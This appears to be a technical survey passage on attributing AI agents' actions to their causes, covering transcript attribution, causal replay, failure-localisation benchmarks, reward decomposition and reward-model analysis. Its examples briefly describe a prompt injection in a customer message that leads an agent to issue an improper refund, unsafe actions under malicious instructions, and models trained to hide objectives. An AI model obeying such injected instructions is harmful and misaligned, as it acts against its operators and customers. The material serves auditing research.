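The agent needed the user ID to find the booking. At turn 24 it combined the insurance field with the health reason, and at turn 28 it relayed the conclusion. A method that scores all earlier turns in a single pass gives its highest score to turn 27, which confirms the cancellation but contains nothing about insurance. The method misses turns 3 and 23.

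### Scoring the transcript in one pass

Context attribution scores the parts of a transcript by their influence on a particular piece of text that the model wrote after reading them. ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2024, does this by hiding sentences. It hides about half of them at random, runs the model, and records the probability of the same target words, without generating anything new. After many such runs (64 in Tang and colleagues' tests), it fits a simple formula to the results:

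log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w_1·z_1 + w_2·z_2 + … + w_n·z_n

Here p is the probability of the target words, z_j is 1 if sentence j was visible and 0 if it was hidden, and the weight w_j is that sentence's score. The fitting procedure sets most weights to exactly zero. This is necessary because conversations in one of Tang and colleagues' two datasets have a median of 77 sentences, so there are more weights to estimate than runs.

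AT2, a 2025 method from the same group, avoids the repeated runs by using the model's attention weights. A language model has many sets of these weights, called heads, and some indicate which text matters better than others. AT2 learns in advance how much to count each head, using experiments in which text was hidden. It can then score a new transcript after one run of the model.

Neither method accounts for the fact that the agent wrote some of the transcript. By turn 28 the agent had already worked out the customer's eligibility, so it could rely on that conclusion and had little need to look at the evidence again. Tang and colleagues call the resulting loss of the original source "provenance collapse".

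### Repeating the attribution at each turn

Their remedy, Tokengeist, applies a single-pass method again and again, moving backwards through the conversation:

1. It scores every sentence that comes before the words to explain. Each turn gets the score of its highest-scoring sentence, and the three best turns go forward.
2. If a turn came from the user or the system instructions, the trail stops there, because the model did not write it.
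3. If a turn is a tool result, the trail goes straight to the agent's turn that called the tool. This step needs no scoring, and none would be possible with attention, since the model did not generate the result.
4. If the agent wrote the turn, the whole turn becomes the new text to explain, and the procedure starts again using only what came before it.
5. The trail ends after eight links at most. Tokengeist then removes any link that scores less than 85% of the strongest link from the same turn.

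Trails that reach the same turn join, so the result is a graph rather than a set of separate chains. In the airline conversation, one trail ends at the health reason in turn 23. The other passes through the insurance field and the lookup that produced it, and ends at the user ID in turn 3.

To test this on more conversations, Tang and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,970 targets (pieces of agent text to explain) from 685 conversations. Most of the conversations come from the shop and airline tasks of *τ-bench*, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, and the rest come from ConFETTI, a set of tool-calling dialogues. GPT-5.4 picked the targets, and four OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4, separately drew a graph for each. A majority vote among three of the four determined the final graphs, which serve as the answer key. Three of the researchers reviewed an early version of the graphs for 100 targets, and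 people settled the 1.1% of cases in which no two models agreed, but nobody drew a graph from scratch.

The main measure is source recall, the share of the answer key's original sources that a method reaches. With attention averaged over all heads, a single pass reached 11–38% of them, depending on the dataset and on which of four small open-weight models was used. Tokengeist reached 82–94% with the same attention scores. Averaged attention is a weak starting point, though, and other single-pass methods reached up to 58.5%.

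Original sources also tend to be far back in a conversation, so a single pass might miss them because of distance alone. Tang and colleagues separated the effect of distance from that of intermediate turns. Among ConFETTI sources within four turns of the claim, a single pass with attention found 65% of those that the claim used directly, but only 30% of those that reached it through one or two intermediate turns. On *τ-bench* the figures were 59% and 21%. Intermediate turns therefore cause much of the loss. Distance also causes some of it, since the single pass found only 32% of direct sources ten or more turns back on ConFETTI and 19% on *τ-bench*.

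### Where information came from and what caused the action

An auditor can use this trail to check the refund claim. Turns 9 and 23 contain the evidence, and if the agent had got the insurance status wrong, the trail would help show where the error arose. The trail doesn't establish why the agent made the claim. If the agent promised a refund to everyone who cancelled with a sympathetic story, the conversation and the trail could be identical, even though the insurance field had no effect on the claim.

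In one control experiment, Tang and colleagues replaced attention with a scorer that only compares the meaning of sentences and uses nothing from inside the model that wrote or read the conversation. With the recursive procedure, it still found 81% of the sources on ConFETTI and 77% on *τ-bench*, but it was much worse at finding the right links between turns. Most of the original sources can therefore be found from the text alone, so source recall depends little on the policy. Tang and colleagues say that their scores measure agreement with the annotations and not with the model's internal causes.

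Outsiders cannot read GPT-4.1's attention weights, so the main *τ-bench* results use the weights of a small model reading GPT-4.1's transcript. These weights indicate which earlier text helps the small model account for the agent's words. As a check, Tang and colleagues had two of the small models rewrite the agent's turns and then attribute their own text. The recursive procedure beat the single pass there as well, which shows that its advantage does not come from a mismatch between the models. However, this check can't show whether a small model's attributions match what happened inside GPT-4.1.

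In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) used small models to find the sources of another model's actions. On a subset with an open-weight agent, they could compare the small models' results with the agent's own internal signals. Some of the small models ranked the annotated source higher than the acting model did, although they often disagreed with it about what to do. Liu and colleagues take this as support for using small stand-ins. It also suggests that the benchmark measures how well a model reads the transcript rather than how well it identifies the agent's workings, which should worry anyone who takes such a trail as a record of the agent's decision. Liu and colleagues state that their method does not establish causes inside the acting model.

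Their main point is that "why did the agent do this?" is often several questions. When an agent cancels a reservation, for example, it may choose the cancellation tool because of the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, but take the reservation number from the customer's first request. A method that ranks the parts of the history only once for the whole action can't separate these influences.

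Liu and colleagues therefore give the auditor's question to the attribution method. If the question is about the reservation number, the method presents a small model with two options, the action the agent took and an alternative that leaves the number open. It uses gradients to measure how sensitive the small model's preference is to each earlier word, and gives more weight to words related to the question. On 1,041 test questions about GPT-4.1 agents in simulated service and office tasks, a combination of three small models picked the annotated source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole transcript. When the researchers instead asked about a different aspect of the same action, the source for the original question fell in the ranking and the source for the new question rose.

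### Measuring when an action becomes likely

Another way to find the important step is to track how the probability of the action changes during the conversation. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service agent that issues a refund when the customer has only asked about a delayed parcel. Nothing fails, and the customer may even be pleased, so a tool that looks for errors finds none. But the agent's memory contains a record of earlier refunds that earned high ratings.

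Their method divides the history into components, such as a message, a tool result or a retrieved memory, and reveals them to the model one by one. After each component it computes the probability of the action that the agent eventually took. The score of component i is

g_i = log p(a | C_1, …, C_i) − log p(a | C_1, …, C_{i−1})

where a is the action and C_1 to C_i are the components revealed so far. Some invented numbers for the refund case show how the score behaves:

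| Revealed so far | Probability of the refund call | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.0001 | – |
| + customer's message with the order number | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| + memory of well-rated refunds | 0.40 | 3.7 |
| + agent's written reasoning | 0.90 | 0.8 |

The memory rightly gets a high score, but the customer's message gets a higher one because the agent could hardly have written a correct refund call without the order number. The message explains which order the agent refunded, but not why it issued a refund at all. Scoring with logarithms makes this worse, because a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 is larger on a log scale than a rise from 0.01 to 0.40.

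A second stage looks for the decisive sentence within a high-scoring component. Qian and colleagues add two quantities, the fall in log-probability when the sentence is missing and the change when the model sees that sentence alone instead of the full text. The log-probability with the full text appears in both with opposite signs and cancels, which leaves

score = log p(a | only the sentence) − log p(a | everything except the sentence)

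The first term requires the model to rate a refund call in an unusual context, a single sentence with no instructions or customer messages.

Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight conversations they had constructed, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as both the agent and the model under analysis. Five people marked the sentences that seemed most likely to have led to the action. In 94% of cases, the method's top-ranked sentence was one that all five had marked, compared with 81% when sentences were scored only by the effect of removing them. Eight conversations are too few to say much about this difference, and the markings show only which sentences looked responsible to readers.

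Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*. They collected 1,351 trajectories of tool-using language-model agents, many of them under attack from malicious instructions, and used language models to help label one primary cause for each action. They compared the component scores above with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much less likely the action becomes when one component is removed from the full history. The table gives the share of trajectories in which each method ranked the labelled cause first.

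| Action to explain | Trajectories scored | Revealing in order | Leaving one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | 409 | 0.621 | 0.372 |
| Unsafe action | 531 | 0.341 | 0.541 |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 409 | 0.154 | 0.697 |
| All | 1,349 | 0.369 | 0.537 |

Leaving one out works better overall, but revealing the history in order works better for ordinary tasks, likely because of repetition. The user's request typically causes an ordinary action, and the agent's later steps tend to restate that request, so removing the original changes little. Revealing the history in order credits the first mention. The results by distance fit this explanation, although Chen and colleagues did not test it. When other steps came between the cause and an ordinary action, leaving one out ranked the cause first in 12% of cases, against 47% for revealing in order.

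Causes were consistently harder to find when they were further from the action. For unsafe actions, the leave-one-out method found the cause 85% of the time when it came immediately before the action and 37% of the time otherwise. The labels are also less certain than such precise figures imply, because Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some trajectories have more than one plausible explanation.

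### Redrawing a step

All the scores so far keep the recorded action fixed and measure how the text before it relates to it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead lets the conversation turn out differently, to find which step of an agent's run caused a bad outcome. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call does the damage, but the agent made the decision one step earlier.

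To test step k, Shah's software keeps everything before it as recorded and draws a new action from the same policy. The agent then continues to the end, making all its later choices afresh. A rule scores the final outcome, for example 1 if the agent issued an improper refund and 0 if it did not. After K such runs, the effect of the step is

effect_k = 1 − (number of bad outcomes) / K

since the recorded run had a bad outcome. With K = 50 and a true failure rate of 0.3, the estimate has a margin of error of about 0.13 either way.

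This procedure can attribute an improvement to an irrelevant step. Suppose the agent opens with a greeting that has nothing to do with the refund. Redrawing the greeting means rerunning the rest of the conversation, including the decision to refund. If the agent decides better this time, the improvement counts as an effect of the greeting. Any step before the real mistake gets an effect in the same way, so the step with the largest effect is not necessarily the cause.

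Shah responds with a "point-of-commitment" rule, which selects the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero. This is the last point where choosing again could still have kept the run from failing. In the refund example it is the decision, because redrawing the tool call after that rarely changes the outcome.

The step that the rule picks depends partly on the number of runs. More runs give narrower margins, so a late step with a tiny effect can become distinguishable from zero and replace an earlier one with a large effect. A more serious problem is that redrawing only detects mistakes that the policy sometimes avoids. If the agent follows the hidden instruction every time, or always takes its most probable action, redrawing its decision gives the same decision and an effect of zero. The investigator then has to change something else, and Shah's software can also replace a tool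 result, edit the history, force a particular action or switch to another model. In this case, deleting the hidden instruction and rerunning the agent would expose the cause.

### A failure that takes two mistakes

Some failures require more than one wrong step. Suppose a booking assistant hears a date unclearly. It makes a wrong booking only if it accepts the doubtful date without asking and later skips reading the booking back to the caller. In the recorded call it did both. If either step is sampled again, the assistant repeats the mistake at that step with probability 0.3, regardless of what it does at the other step.

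| Recorded steps kept | Probability of a wrong booking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Accepting the date | 0.3 |
| Skipping the read-back | 0.3 |
| Both | 1 |

Redrawing the first mistake also redraws the second, because the second comes later. The probability of a wrong booking falls from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second mistake leaves the first in place, so the probability falls from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, although redrawing both mistakes lowers the probability by only 0.91.

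Shapley values, which the previous section applied to input features, divide the 0.91 properly. The calculation starts with both steps redrawn and restores the recorded mistakes one at a time. If accepting the date is restored first, it adds 0.21 (from 0.09 to 0.3), and skipping the read-back adds the remaining 0.70. In the opposite order, skipping the read-back adds 0.21 and accepting the date adds 0.70. Each mistake therefore gets the average of 0.21 and 0.70, which is 0.455, and the two shares add up to 0.91.

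Another calculation takes less compute. It subtracts the next step's effect from each step's effect, which gives the amount by which the earlier step raised the probability of failure. If failure counts as a reward of −1 and success as 0, this amount is the negative of the recorded action's advantage, as defined in the first section. In a real conversation, it would also include the effect of chance variation in the tool's or caller's reply. The table compares the three accounts, with an irrelevant greeting and goodbye added to the call.

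| Step | Effect of redrawing | Rise in failure probability | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepting the date | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| Skipping the read-back | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.455 |
| Goodbye | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The raw effects can be misleading, since the greeting has the same effect as the first real mistake. The point-of-commitment rule would identify the skipped read-back but not the accepted date, even though asking about the date would also have prevented the wrong booking. The rise in probability assigns no responsibility to the greeting but most of it to whichever mistake came second, and only the Shapley values assign the two mistakes equal responsibility.

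Their drawback is that one of the four cases requires redrawing the first step while keeping the second as recorded. This is harmless in the example, but a real assistant might ask about the date in the redrawn step, and the recorded line that follows might then make no sense.

Shah tested both calculations on small artificial processes with planted causes. In one with the same two-mistake structure, the software estimated Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and close to zero for an irrelevant third. The estimated total was 0.909, compared with the exact value of 0.91. In another, the point-of-commitment rule found the planted step. These tests show that the software calculates what it should, but they are the only validation. The support agent with the hidden instruction is a demonstration, so the method's accuracy on real agents' failures is still unknown.

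### Finding the mistake in a failed run

Most research on this problem tests whether a method can identify the step responsible for a recorded failure without rerunning anything. The best-known benchmark is Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in 2025. It contains logs from systems of several language-model agents working together on a task. An algorithm generated some of these systems, and people built the others by hand.

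*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels a step as a decisive error if a failed run would succeed once that step's action is replaced with a correct one and the system is run again from there, with everything before it unchanged. The earliest decisive error is the root cause. For the wrong booking, that is accepting the date, whereas under the point-of-commitment rule it is skipping the read-back. These two root causes are at opposite ends of the same chain of mistakes, so a method that follows one convention can score badly against labels based on the other.

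Unlike redrawing an action from the policy, supplying a correct one can expose a mistake that the policy makes every time. But if the later steps are random, a run may still succeed after a harmless early action, such as a greeting, is replaced, only because the agent was luckier the second time.

When the benchmark appeared, the best method identified the right step about 14% of the time. The original tests used GPT-4o to read the logs, and on the algorithm-generated ones, all three prompting methods did worse than picking a step at random. Accuracy has since risen a good deal. The table gives the percentage of logs for which each method identified the right step. Liu and colleagues list the first three rows, and Jin and colleagues report the others.

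| Method | Algorithm-generated | Hand-built |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| AgenTracer | 37.3 | 20.7 |
| CHIEF | 39.8 | 24.1 |
| ReCast | 45.4 | 33.3 |

AgenTracer is a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on failures with known causes. These failures were created by replaying failed runs with corrected actions and by planting faults. CHIEF uses a language model to turn the log into a graph of causes and search backwards through it. ReCast passes the log through a separate language model, Qwen3.5-27B, and trains a small network to rank the steps using that model's internal activations.

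Even ReCast names the wrong step in more than half of the algorithm-generated logs in Who&When and two thirds of the hand-built ones. It reached 91.4% accuracy on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, but it had trained on other tasks from that benchmark. The newer logs also seem easier, since GPT-5.6 Luna reached 63.6% when reading them step by step, about twice its score on the original algorithm-generated logs. For both the original Who&When and TraceElephant, another set of multi-agent failures, ReCast trained on separate data. It was right in 35.7% and 27.0% of cases in TraceElephant's two parts. A developer using ReCast on a new system should probably expect accuracy closer to these lower figures than to 91%.

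### Cost, side effects and imperfect replay

Attribution from a transcript can be fast. On one data-centre graphics processor, a single pass with attention took Tang and colleagues about 0.2 seconds per claim, and Tokengeist took 0.6 to 1.4 seconds. In theory, three branches at each of eight levels could require thousands of passes, but most branches soon reach a user's message and stop. The choice of scorer affects running time more. With ContextCite inside the recursive procedure, a *τ-bench* claim took 70 seconds on average and 817 at worst.

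Replay takes more compute than transcript methods because the agent has to write new text and call tools again. Testing every step of a 20-step conversation with 50 runs each means completing 1,000 partial conversations. Shapley values require many more runs. Shah samples random orders of the steps instead of trying them all, but 30 orders for the same conversation would still mean about 30,000 runs. It would make sense to use a transcript method to choose a few suspicious steps, then test only those by replay.

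Those reruns must not have real effects. Replaying the refund decision 50 times against the live system could issue dozens of refunds. Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope and uses imitation tools that give reproducible answers. An accurate imitation of an airline's tools would need the bookings, prices and available seats as they were at the time of the original call, and few companies are likely to store these for every conversation.

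The replay may also differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the step under test. Language models on shared servers can give different outputs for the same input even with randomness switched off, because the arithmetic varies slightly with the other requests they process at the same time. Shah's software reports how often a replayed agent repeats its recorded action, which shows the investigator how good the reconstruction is. He found that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed repeated its actions exactly. Even with a fixed seed, the original customer isn't there to answer new questions. If the replayed agent asks one, a simulated user has to answer it, and the measured effect of the step then depends on that answer.

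## Explaining an action by the rewards it is expected to bring

A booking assistant may check a date with the caller because a wrong booking is worse than an extra turn. This reason concerns what could happen later in the call, so tracing the action back through the transcript will not reveal it. But if the policy chooses actions by estimating future rewards, those estimates may reveal the reason.

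### Splitting the expected return

An action value Q(s, a) is a single number, which doesn't show what the agent expects to gain or lose. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, divide the reward into named parts before training, and the network learns a separate action value for each part. If Q_c(s, a) is the expected return from part c alone, then

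Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

To explain why the agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂, they subtract the values part by part:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

Suppose that a version of the booking assistant always takes the action with the higher value, and that it can either ask the caller to confirm the date or book at once. These are some invented values:

| Part of the reward | Confirm | Book | Difference |
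|---|---|---|---|
| Successful booking | 15 | 14 | +1 |
| Turn cost | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Wrong booking | −1 | −6 | +5 |
| Total | 11 | 7 | +4 |

Confirming has the higher total, by 4. Three differences are easy to read, but some rewards have many more parts (over ten for an agent that played the video game Dota 2). Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore report a "minimal sufficient explanation", the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. Here the only disadvantage is the extra turn (−2), and the lower risk of a wrong booking (+5) is enough to outweigh it. The explanation leaves out the slightly better chance of success because the assistant would have confirmed without it.

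A second set contains the disadvantages that make all of those advantages necessary. If the extra turns lowered the expected reward by 5.5 instead of 2, the lower risk alone would no longer outweigh them, and the explanation would also have to include the better chance of success (5 + 1 = 6). The extra turns would be the critical disadvantage, since their 5.5 outweighs the 5 that remains without the smaller advantage. If confirming were better in every respect, both sets would be empty.

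### Estimates that describe the same policy

The parts make sense together only if they all assume the same future behaviour. Juozapaitis and colleagues ensure this with an algorithm they call drQ. After each step, it finds the next action a⁺ with the highest *total* value, and moves the estimate for every part towards

r_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a⁺)

where r_c is the reward just received for part c and s′ is the new situation. An older method, HRA, instead uses whichever next action is best for each part. In the booking assistant, HRA's turn-cost estimate would assume that the assistant ends the call as soon as possible, while its wrong-booking estimate would assume that it keeps checking. No assistant could do both.

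In a small grid world with gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster, an HRA agent stood next to the treasure and walked into a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, and the separate values for each reward showed that HRA's estimates for every other move included both the treasure and some gold elsewhere. The agent therefore kept choosing other moves and collected neither. The grid was small enough to compute the true values, and drQ's estimates nearly matched them, while HRA's were far off.

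HRA's values are faithful in the sense that the agent added them up to choose its action, but they incorrectly predict the rewards it will receive. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) used HRA to train the agents for its user studies (covered in a later section), so the values participants saw may have been wrong in the same way.

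The explanation shows the rewards the network predicts, and these predictions may be wrong whichever algorithm trains it. Some errors are easy to spot. When Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an HRA agent on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, they noticed large positive values for parts of the reward that could only be penalties. They traced these to small early errors that training had amplified, which a single total would have hidden. Errors are harder to spot when the values look reasonable. If the assistant's wrong-booking value is −6 and the true figure is −2, an engineer could not tell from the explanation alone and would have to compare the estimate with the losses that followed similar bookings in recorded calls.

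Designers often add "shaping" rewards, which are small extra rewards that guide learning. In Lunar Lander, the explanations for a drQ agent near the landing pad consisted almost entirely of the shaping rewards for speed and for distance to the pad, even though avoiding a crash should matter most there. In an assistant, a similar check might reveal that a small penalty per turn drives decisions that should depend on the risk of a wrong booking.

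### Which assistants have such values

Older dialogue managers suit this method fairly well because their reward usually has separate parts. The Alexa game-finding assistant would suit it less well because its reward had no penalty for each turn.

In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) point out that designers need to know the reward's structure before training, and that the separate values don't show which parts of the observation they depend on. The booking assistant's −6, for example, doesn't show whether the network was responding to the recogniser's low confidence or to something else. For each part of the reward, Lu and colleagues train a filter that lets through only the relevant information. Another option would be to calculate Shapley values for the wrong-booking estimate alone. The −6 also doesn't describe what would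 go wrong. Explanations that predict the next situations can do this, and they are more common. Saulières counts 16 works that use expected states and ten that use expected rewards.

The explanation is also less direct when a separate network chooses the actions. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the method to actor–critic algorithms, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates the values used to train it. The separate values then explain why the critic gives an action a high value, but the actor may choose a different one.

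Language-model assistants rarely come with estimates of the rewards each action is expected to bring. Their reward is often a single score for the whole conversation, with no separate components. Some methods, such as GRPO, train no value network. When training does include one, it typically estimates the value of the situation rather than of each reply the model might have written.

### Deriving an advantage from two models

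There is an indirect way to estimate an advantage for these assistants, which uses the penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting version. At a given point in the conversation, this kind of training looks for the probabilities π(a) that maximise

Σ_a π(a) · Q(a) − β · Σ_a π(a) · log( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model π_ref, which is usually the model before reinforcement learning. β sets the strength of the penalty. Q(a) is the expected return after action a, minus the penalties still to come.

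At the best solution, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot improve the result. The derivative with respect to π(a), which is Q(a) − β · log( π(a) / π_ref(a) ) − β, must therefore be the same for every action. The final −β is the same for all of them anyway, so the rest must also equal some constant V:

Q(a) − β · log( π(a) / π_ref(a) ) = V

Rearranging gives

β · log( π(a) / π_ref(a) ) = Q(a) − V

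The right-hand side is an advantage, and the left-hand side can be computed using only β and the probabilities from the two models. If β is 0.1 and training raised the probability of calling the booking tool from 0.02 to 0.40, the advantage is 0.1 × log(20), or about 0.30 reward units.

This advantage differs slightly from the one defined in the first section, because V is the policy's average value minus a penalty for departing from the reference model. Suppose the only alternative to booking is asking a question, whose probability fell from 0.98 to 0.60. The advantage of asking is 0.1 × log(0.60 / 0.98), or about −0.05. Booking is then worth about 0.35 more than asking, and 0.21 more than the policy's average value before the penalty.

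*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Li et al., 2026) calls this quantity the "progress advantage" and proves the relation for agents that talk to users and call tools. Earlier work treated the log ratio as the reward itself, which is correct only if each action fully determines what happens next. In a conversation, the caller may happen to volunteer the date, which raises the expected reward through no action of the assistant's. The log ratios therefore don't add up to the total reward, but each one still equals an advantage because Q averages over the possible replies.

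The relation holds only at the optimum, and training may stop well short of it, especially for actions that the model rarely took. Using the relation also requires knowing the true reference model and β, which outsiders seldom do. Later training for another purpose changes the probabilities too, and that change would be mistaken for an advantage. If the reward was flawed, the advantage is flawed too. For example, a model that learned to skip confirmations because they weren't included in the score would have a positive log ratio for skipping them.

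Some algorithms have no explicit penalty and instead limit how far each update can change the probabilities. Oh and colleagues argue that the relation also covers these algorithms, because a model that stays within the limit has a small KL divergence from its reference. This argument is weaker than the proof, because a small divergence doesn't make each log ratio proportional to an advantage, and a limit on each update still allows a large change over thousands of updates. The twentyfold rise in the example is far outside the range where their approximation holds.

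### Log ratios as scores for agents

Oh and colleagues tested how useful these log ratios are. They paired each released model with an earlier version of itself and left out β, which only changes the scale. In one test, each model made eight attempts at every task, and a scoring method chose one of them. The table gives the average success rate over four benchmarks of tool use, shopping and airline service.

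| Chosen attempt | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| Best of the other scoring methods | 33.6% | 55.8% |
| Log ratio | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| A successful one whenever there was one | 45.4% | 67.5% |

The gains were largest in shopping and airline service. On AgentDojo, a set of general tool-use tasks, both models did better with a single attempt and randomness switched off.

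The scores also helped to predict whether a conversation would succeed. We can measure this by the chance that a successful conversation scores higher than a failed one, where random guessing would give 0.5. For four models, this was 0.72 to 0.87 on the airline tasks of *τ²-Bench* and 0.66 to 0.72 on the shop tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, usually did worse on the airline tasks (0.52 to 0.73) but did better on the shop tasks for three of the four models. There were only 50 airline tasks, and one of the models, Qwen3-14B, solved 12% of them, so its airline result depends on six successes.

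In one example, an agent correctly refused to cancel a reservation. The log ratios were positive for its tool calls and for most of the words about the relevant rule, such as "business class", even though the trained model gave these low probabilities. The log ratios are closer to an explanation because they show which parts of the answer training had made more likely.

None of these tests compares the scores with true advantages, and the scores may instead indicate how sensible a step is in general, rather than its expected reward under the acting policy. Log ratios from Gemma4-4B predicted success in Qwen3.5-9B's conversations slightly better than Qwen3.5-9B's own log ratios did (0.75 against 0.72). Similarly, the method came close to AgenTracer at finding mistakes in the Who&When logs from hand-built agent systems, even though those systems ran on GPT-4o and the log ratios came from smaller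 models.

Most of the experiments also used a base model in place of the true reference. To see how much this matters, Oh and colleagues trained a small model on two puzzle games, so that they knew the true reference, and used the log ratios to choose among 128 attempts. On Sokoban, where each move has a fixed result, using the true reference led to a successful attempt every time, while using the base model improved on random choice by only 4.1 percentage points. On FrozenLake, where moves sometimes have unintended results, the choice of reference made little difference, and every version fell well short of the best possible choice. The researchers add that their assumption that released models are near-optimal is very hard to test from outside.

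### Looking inside the reward model

If a reward model supplied the training signal, researchers can examine that model directly. A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of a probability for each token. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, uses the form of this last step,

r = w · h + b

where h is the list of numbers the network has computed by the end of the answer, and w and b are fixed. Every layer adds its own numbers to h, so the reward divides exactly into a contribution from each layer. Nadaf applied this to two open-weight reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, using about 695 pairs of better and worse answers.

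By this measure, the final processing block matters most, ranking among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 pairs. To test whether components with larger contributions also have more influence on the reward, Nadaf took one pair for each of three qualities, replaced a component's output for the better answer with its output for the worse one, and measured how much the reward changed. In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the final block had the largest contribution (5.60), but swapping its output had almost no effect. Swapping the first block's output changed the reward by 30.31. Across all the components, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

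Nadaf suggests that the network compensates for changes to late blocks through other paths. That explanation is hard to apply to the final block, which has almost nothing after it. A simpler possibility is that the final block adds about the same amount to both answers, so swapping would make little difference. Either way, a large contribution doesn't show why one answer scored higher than the other.

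The software also includes paired tests for bias, which compare the scores of two answers that differ in a feature such as length or confidence. The results are effect sizes (Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the spread), and a positive value means the model scores the longer or more confident version higher on average.

| Bias | Pairs | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 | −1.13 | −0.02 |
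| Confidence | 2 | −2.08 | +2.40 |

On the two pairs tested, Skywork penalises confident answers and ArmoRM rewards them. With so few pairs, the estimated spread is little more than a guess, and one unusual example could reverse the sign of either effect. Nadaf calls the effect sizes unstable, recommends 10 to 30 times as many pairs, and advises users to supply their own pairs.

Nadaf also added a direction associated with a concept to Skywork's activations and measured the reward, and the results give a further reason for caution. Adding "verbosity" or "confidence" raised the reward, the opposite of what the paired tests suggest. Adding "hedging" raised it almost as much as "confidence" did. Since hedging and confidence are near opposites, the directions may share something more general, such as a resemblance to answers that people prefer.

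A different approach explains a reward model's score for an answer using the model's training data. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) searches the human comparisons used to train the model for those most similar to the answer. Even the most similar comparison may be quite different from the answer, so the method looks for a weighted combination of comparisons that matches it more closely. Many combinations can match equally well, which makes it doubtful that any one of them is *the* reason for the score.

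### From the reward model to the policy

The relation derived above shows that the effect of a reward model's bias on the policy depends on the size of the bias, on β and on the reference model. Suppose the reference model writes an overlong answer 1% of the time, and the reward model gives length a small undeserved bonus. With β = 0.1 and everything else equal, a bonus of 0.05 raises the share of overlong answers to only 1.6%, while a bonus of 0.3 raises it to 17%. The method above instead assumes that if the policy gave an answer, the reward model must score it highly, so explaining the score explains the answer. Nadaf likewise writes in the introduction that a policy inherits the reward model's wrong preferences "exactly, often amplified".

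A policy may also never try the behaviour that the reward model overrates, or other rewards and later training may cancel the bias. Conversely, a habit may come from the text the model first learned to imitate rather than from the reward model. Nadaf proposes a future experiment to test whether removing a bias from a reward model would remove it from a policy trained on that model. Showing that an assistant favours long answers requires testing the assistant, and even that may not be enough for models trained to hide an objective, which a later section covers.

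### Trade-offs between several objectives

Some policies receive the relative importance of several objectives as an input. An assistant could, for example, give equal weight to successful bookings and short calls. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, explain such trade-offs by finding out which habits serve which objective. Their method uses the returns that policies actually collect, so it needs no value estimates:

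1. It records the policy's behaviour at a chosen weighting, in this case 25 episodes of up to 500 steps.
2. It cuts the recordings into overlapping segments of 20 steps and converts each into a list of numbers.
3. It groups similar segments into clusters.
4. It trains a smaller copy of the policy on all the recordings, and further copies that each leave out one cluster.
5. It compares the returns of the copies for each objective.

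They tested this on simulated robots. One of them, a two-legged runner, had to balance speed against saving energy. With equal weights, the results were:

| Training data for the copy | Speed return | Energy-saving return |
|---|---|---|
| All clusters | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Leaving out cluster 0 made the robot faster but less energy-efficient, so the behaviour in that cluster appears to save energy but slow the robot down. Recordings support this interpretation, showing short, slow hops in cluster 0 and longer strides in the others. The paper's discussion section reverses the result, but the returns and the recordings both support the interpretation given here.

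The method explains an imperfect copy of the policy. The original policy's speed return was 1,975, about 10% higher than the copy's. In the table, with the two objectives weighted equally, the copy trained on everything averages 1,955, while the copy trained without cluster 0 averages 2,100. Removing useful behaviour should not improve the total that training aims for, so some of the difference may come from how well each copy happened to train.

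Rajapakse and colleagues acknowledge that a fall in both returns is similarly ambiguous. The missing behaviour may have served both objectives, or the copy may have had too little data. When they gave speed three times the weight of energy saving, leaving out any one cluster made almost no difference, perhaps because the remaining clusters contained similar behaviour.

In a booking assistant, a cluster might consist of repeated confirmations, and a copy trained without them might complete calls faster but make more wrong bookings. *TREX* does not report such a test, and its experiments cover only robots. For a language model, training a new copy for every cluster would take a lot of compute, and a smaller copy might not share the habits to be explained.

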